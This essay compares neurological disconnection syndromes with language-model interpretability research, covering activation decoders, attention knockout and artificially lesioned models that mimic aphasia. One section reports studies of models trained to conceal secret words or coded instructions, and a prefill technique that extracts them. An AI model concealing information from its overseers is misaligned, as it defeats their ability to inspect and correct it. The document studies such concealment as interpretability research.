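The two decoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, but almost none of one decoder's claims were true. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an announcement for general readers, states that descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves. In this experiment, however, the accuracy of the better decoder's claims fell by nearly two-thirds.

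A few correct words may be enough for reconstruction. Even the false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly, and a decoder trained only on the part of each summary about that word scored 0.67. The experiment used one small, older model and a fifth of the documents Anthropic used for that model. Since Anthropic's Opus decoder was far more accurate, the problem may be less severe in larger systems.

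Šekrst and Geld explain why a description with such errors can still get a good reconstruction score. Suppose a description includes the claims that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim might be enough to identify the vector. If so, the reconstructor would do equally well if the second were false or missing. Šekrst and Geld conclude that these decoders identify activations without explaining what they do. They base this conclusion on an argument about what the score measures, not on an experiment.

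They accept that editing "reward" to "penalty" shows that the activation affects the choice. But the activation could represent the prompt's instructions instead of a belief about rewards, and the edit might change the choice in either case. Likewise, an activation that seems to express awareness of a test may only reflect that the prompt looks artificial. This ambiguity is a serious problem for reports about why a model did something. It matters less when the missing information is a fact such as 491, because the report may only need to identify that fact.

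### Putting questions to an activation

Activation oracles answer a chosen question about an activation instead of describing it freely. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained them on about a million examples. They gave a copy of the model a question and a row of placeholder symbols, then added the recorded activations at the positions of those symbols early in the network. The training questions covered hidden instructions, yes-or-no judgements about texts, and the words before or after a passage.

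They then tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read activations. On versions of Llama 3.3 70B that followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time and the earlier method 52%.

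On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only the models' words outperformed the oracle. The most successful method of this kind was to begin the user's message with a phrase such as "The secret is" and let the model finish it. When this works, the model was withholding a secret it could already put into words without an outside decoder.

An oracle can also recover much less information than the model itself can report. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then recorded the models' activations on the text "My name is" followed by one of the names. From these activations, the oracles correctly answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people. A model may not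 retrieve a person's favourite food until it is asked, in which case the recorded activations would not have contained the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues did not train the oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often answer with little evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by about 10 percentage points. When they asked one to explain a model's answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, its explanation was a made-up story about memorable brand names. A question suggests what kind of answer would fit, much as asking about corners led Geschwind and Kaplan's patient to describe the corners of a coin.

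These decoders give their answers to a researcher, so they don't improve the original model's ability to report its state. If researchers put a decoder's description into the model's prompt, the model could name the information by reading it. This would resemble cross-cueing, and the model would repeat any mistakes in the description.

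## Where does the neurological comparison break down?

A model that reads a decoder's description of its own state resembles a patient who cues himself, but the patient is making up for a pathway he has lost. Geschwind and Kaplan's patient had presumably named objects in his left hand for about forty years before his illness. Each part of the process must have worked, so when naming failed, a damaged link between the parts was a likely explanation. A model that can't report something may never have learned to. Aerni and colleagues' models, for example, had never been trained to describe the faces they drew.

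Geschwind noted that people who never develop a corpus callosum, unlike people who lose one, lack the usual disconnection syndromes. He thought that an early defect makes the brain more likely to use other routes. If models are similar, a model that lacks a direct route should develop another when training rewards it for doing so. A lasting gap between what it holds and what it can report may only mean that training never rewarded closing it.

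One defence of the comparison is that what a system can do now may matter more than how it got there. Disconnection strictly means losing a pathway, which these models have not done. But the predictions about which tasks fail and which survive depend only on the pathway being absent. Geschwind himself suspected that some parts of a healthy brain are so weakly connected that they barely interact, and that some connections take years to develop in children. The reason a pathway is absent matters more for the remedy. Practice taught Qwen3-32B to report its preference weights, whereas years of recovery did not let J.W. compare digits across his hemispheres.

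A disconnection also requires both of the disconnected parts to work, which isn't a safe assumption for a model. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) compared models with people on 51 visual tasks, including naming silhouettes and matching related objects. A neurologist checks a patient's basic vision before diagnosing optic aphasia, and researchers need to check each new model's basic vision before attributing its naming errors to a disconnection.

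### A hemisphere can act on what it knows

Geschwind and Kaplan's patient often failed to carry out spoken commands with his left hand, but he could tie his shoelaces with both hands when asked. Geschwind proposed that the left hemisphere understood the request and started moving the right hand, and that the right hemisphere saw the movement and joined in. On this account, the right hemisphere could see, control the left hand and use a skill it had learned itself.

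A successful probe doesn't show that the model can use the information the probe detects. Many of the hidden answers that researchers have found in text models are therefore weaker evidence of usable information than the patient's left-hand responses were.

The comparison is stronger where researchers have shown that a model uses the information, as with the drawn faces and Qwen3-32B's choices. Neurologists also learn what information a hemisphere holds only from its performance on tasks. By Geschwind's account of recognition, a model that responds appropriately to an object has recognised it in the same sense as a hemisphere that does.

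### When use and report are both made of words

The patient could draw an object with the left hand, without using speech. But a text model has to give both an object's name and its use in words, so a general fault in producing words could make both answers wrong.

Some patients fail at one spoken task but not another, so a shared output does not rule out a selective gap. In conduction aphasia, a person understands speech fairly well but has great trouble repeating it. Geschwind thought the usual cause was damage to fibres linking the area that understands speech with the area that produces it. Given the word "president", such a patient might say, "I know who that is—Kennedy," and still be unable to repeat "president".

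These patients also show how hard it is to tell which route an answer took. They often repeated numbers better than words, and one said "seventy-five" for "three-quarters". Geschwind suspected that they were saying whatever the numbers brought to mind, often the same number, rather than repeating what they heard. Another patient, asked to repeat his surname, gave his brothers' first names and his own before he succeeded. If he had gone through those names silently, his answer would have looked like ordinary repetition. A model can go through similar intermediate steps within its layers, so a correct answer about an object's use doesn't show that the model bypassed the object's name.

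*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) applies the split-brain comparison to a gap between two kinds of text. It uses the term "computational split-brain syndrome" for models that can explain an algorithm but can't reliably carry it out. This is close to the reverse of anomia, in which the verbal report fails. The gap also needn't involve information the model holds but can't report, since a model can learn an explanation without learning the procedure. The paper is from July 2025, so its claims about what models can't carry out may no longer hold.

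### Where could anyone cut a language model?

In a split-brain patient, a surgeon has cut the connection between the two hemispheres. A language model has no obvious place for such a cut, because all its layers read from and write to the residual stream. Dehaene and Naccache consider such physical differences largely irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious. The differences matter more in a comparison with disconnection anomia, because a disconnection is a fault in a particular route.

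There is, however, a separate residual stream for each token position, and information moves between positions only through attention. At each position, the model gives every available position j a score, s_j, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight_j = e^(s_j) ÷ (sum of e^(s_k) over all available positions k).

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses attention knockout, which sets chosen attention scores to −∞. The corresponding weights become 0, and the others increase so that they still add up to 1. If an attention head gave an image patch a weight of 0.5 and two words weights of 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the patch would change the weights to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The patch's vector would still be there, but this head could no longer pass it on.

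Blocking attention is much closer to cutting a bundle of fibres than to destroying a region. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) describes blocking all attention from the question to the picture in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B, and predicts that visual information will become "trapped" among the image tokens. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) instead blocks the answer's access to the picture, either from the start or after a chosen number of tokens. This block leaves in place the image tokens and whatever the model had already computed.

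A single cut between the picture and the answer may not disconnect them, because the answer can still get visual information from the words of the question if they have already picked it up. In *From Vision to Language* (2026), researchers stopped individual words in two candidate descriptions from receiving information from the picture. In LLaVA-OneVision, the probability of a description often fell most when they cut off the words that distinguished it from the other. Visual information evidently reaches specific words, so a thorough disconnection would have to block those routes too.

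Signals in the brain can also take alternative routes. In 1914 Karl Bonhoeffer described a patient whose stroke had cut the fibres running down from the speech area. This does not normally abolish speech, because signals can cross the corpus callosum and descend on the other side. But most of this patient's corpus callosum was also damaged, and his speech was permanently reduced to one or two words. Geschwind largely accepted Bonhoeffer's explanation that both injuries were needed to isolate the speech area.

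*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* warns that knocking out a route shows how much worse a model performs without it, not whether the model normally uses it. This limits what knockouts can reveal about an undamaged model, but it matters less if the aim is to create a disconnection on purpose.

### Models learn how people describe themselves

Language models learn from text in which people describe their own minds. If a model writes that it recognises an object but can't find the word, it may be repeating what people with anomia say.

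A patient Geschwind discussed shows how much language can continue without understanding. Gas poisoning had destroyed much of a young woman's brain but spared her speech areas and the connections between them. In the nearly ten years she survived, she never showed any sign of understanding language, and the only words she spoke spontaneously were expletives. Yet she echoed what people said to her and learned songs written after she fell ill.

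Patients with milder problems also borrow explanations. Geschwind mentions people with aphasia who blame ill-fitting dentures or a sore throat. The case for disconnection in people never depended on accepting their self-descriptions as accurate. The case in models needn't either, because researchers can rely on object reports instead.

Patients and models still differ in where their state reports could come from. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein had a patient with damage to the corpus callosum who said that someone else was moving her left hand. Doctors at first thought she was paranoid, but her description was a clue to her injury. She is unlikely to have learned it by reading about similar patients, whereas a model trained on medical literature could easily have learned such a description that way. Tests with random preference weights avoid this problem.

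### Patients are few, but models can be rerun

Many of the best-known conclusions about disconnection come from a few patients whose strokes, tumours or epilepsy affected more than one pathway. Neurologists dispute whether optic aphasia is a distinct disorder and what split-brain surgery does to consciousness, partly because no two patients are alike. Researchers studying a language model can instead copy it, damage only one copy and repeat the test thousands of times.

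A model also can't slowly learn to compensate between tests. Dehaene and Naccache point out that conversations do not change its long-term connections. It therefore starts each new conversation without the years of practice at cross-cueing that a patient may have had. However, its attention mechanism can still access everything earlier in the conversation. A model asked about a previous state can reread the text and infer the state, which a patient who only glimpsed a picture cannot do.

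Geschwind warned against inventing a pathway to explain every difference in behaviour, and quoted the psychiatrist Adolf Meyer's complaint that clinicians treated white matter as a "cornucopia of all the desirable conduction paths". Researchers who can easily test thousands of cuts in a model face a similar risk, because they will probably find one that produces the expected symptom. But other researchers can then try the same cut on new questions, which is rarely possible with a stroke.

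### What happens when researchers damage a model?

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for attention heads whose removal would make a text model sound aphasic. The models had to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and a classifier trained on patients' speech judged the results. The researchers kept removing heads until the classifier gave the desired type of aphasia a probability above one half, then restored any they had not needed to remove.

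In the main comparison, the search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia. Because it was looking for damage with this effect, it shows that damage can have the effect, but not that it usually does. The sets of heads for different types of aphasia also overlapped considerably, so they were not like separate brain regions. The study leaves out results for anomic aphasia, in which the main difficulty is finding words, because when people tell a story it is hard to distinguish from healthy speech.

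In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five text models of about a billion parameters each, without aiming for a particular symptom. All the symptoms they looked for appeared, but in very different proportions from those in patients. They found anomia in 22.2% of responses from a collection of patients' and healthy speakers' language, but in only 0.3% of the models' responses. The models got stuck in repetitive loops more often (43.4% against 10.9%).

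The tasks may explain part of the difference in anomia, since the models had no pictures to name. Damage can also put a model into a state that never occurred in training, although Roll and colleagues got similar results when they replaced weights with their average instead of zero. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging one layer caused no detectable symptoms, but damaging several did. Like Bonhoeffer's patient, larger models may have other routes that hide the effect of a single injury.

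Picture naming allows a closer comparison with patients. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, published in July 2026, researchers added random noise to LLaVA 1.6, an open model with 13 billion parameters, one layer at a time. Depending on the layer and the amount of noise, the model might call peas "corn" or a tractor "sassd". The researchers compared its mix of errors with those of 278 people who had aphasia after a stroke.

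For 97.8% of the patients, at least one version of the damaged model matched six or more of the seven response categories, to within the normal variation between two tests. For 79.5%, at least one version matched all seven. But these are the best matches from 200,000 runs. When the researchers used each setting's typical result instead of its best-matching run, the share of patients with at least six matches fell to 55.8%.

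They also drew just five results at random for each patient. Real results from the damaged model matched at least six categories for 34.9% of patients. Artificial results, which had realistic numbers of each error but combined them at random, did so for 25.8%. The damaged model's combinations of errors therefore resemble patients' somewhat more than random combinations do, but the advantage is much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

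A model could have the same mix of errors as a patient but make them on different pictures. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tested this in November using the same model, 88 patients and 175 pictures. For each kind of response, they ranked the pictures by how often the patients gave that response, did the same for the damaged model, and correlated the two rankings.

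| Response | Example for a picture of a cat | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | "pen" | 0.44 |
| No response | | 0.42 |
| Related in meaning and sound | "rat" | 0.41 |
| Non-word that sounds similar | "dat" | 0.35 |
| Related in meaning | "dog" | 0.32 |
| Real word that sounds similar (formal error) | "mat" | 0.11 |
| Non-word that sounds different (neologism) | "blorf" | 0.08 |

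The first six correlations are statistically significant and the last two are not. Yang and colleagues had predicted that formal errors and neologisms would not align, because the model chooses tokens without a stage that assembles the sounds of a word. They conclude that people have a separate stage for assembling sounds. The prediction about formal errors was not entirely new, since the July study had already found that the model rarely made them. The correlation for formal errors reached 0.27 at the layer where they aligned best, so the division is less sharp than it appears in the table.

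The six significant correlations are also not independent confirmations, because a picture that is hard for both patients and the model to name, such as a stethoscope, gives more opportunity for several kinds of error. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the rankings (0.50² = 0.25). Excluding failures to respond, the patients' most common error on a picture was never the same as the model's.

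Yang and colleagues also damaged four smaller models: LLaVA-7B, Qwen2-VL and two versions of Molmo. Pictures that were hard for these models again tended to be hard for patients, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.27. This extends the result for correct answers beyond one model, but they did not report whether the smaller models also showed the division between the eight kinds of response. They ran these models with different software, so size may not explain the lower correlations.

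Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, connected LLaVA's errors to places in the brain. They trained a statistical model to predict the location of patients' brain damage from their errors, then gave it the errors of a damaged LLaVA. In 67% of the naming conditions, the predicted damage resembled the real damage of the five patients with the most similar errors more than would be expected by chance. But LLaVA's errors determined both the prediction and the patients it was compared with, so a made-up list of errors might also pass if it looked human enough. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether any layer of LLaVA corresponds to a brain region, and Fridriksson and colleagues do not claim such a correspondence.

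These picture-naming studies examine naming failure after damage to a language system, so they are only indirectly relevant to disconnection. The researchers added noise to the language model's layers but left the vision encoder and the connector linking it to the language model intact. The patients were not selected for a naming problem limited to objects they saw. The researchers also did not check whether the damaged model could still choose a use for an object it had misnamed, or name the object from a definition. Without those checks, calling a tractor "sassd" could result from a lost word, a damaged concept or a blocked route from the picture.
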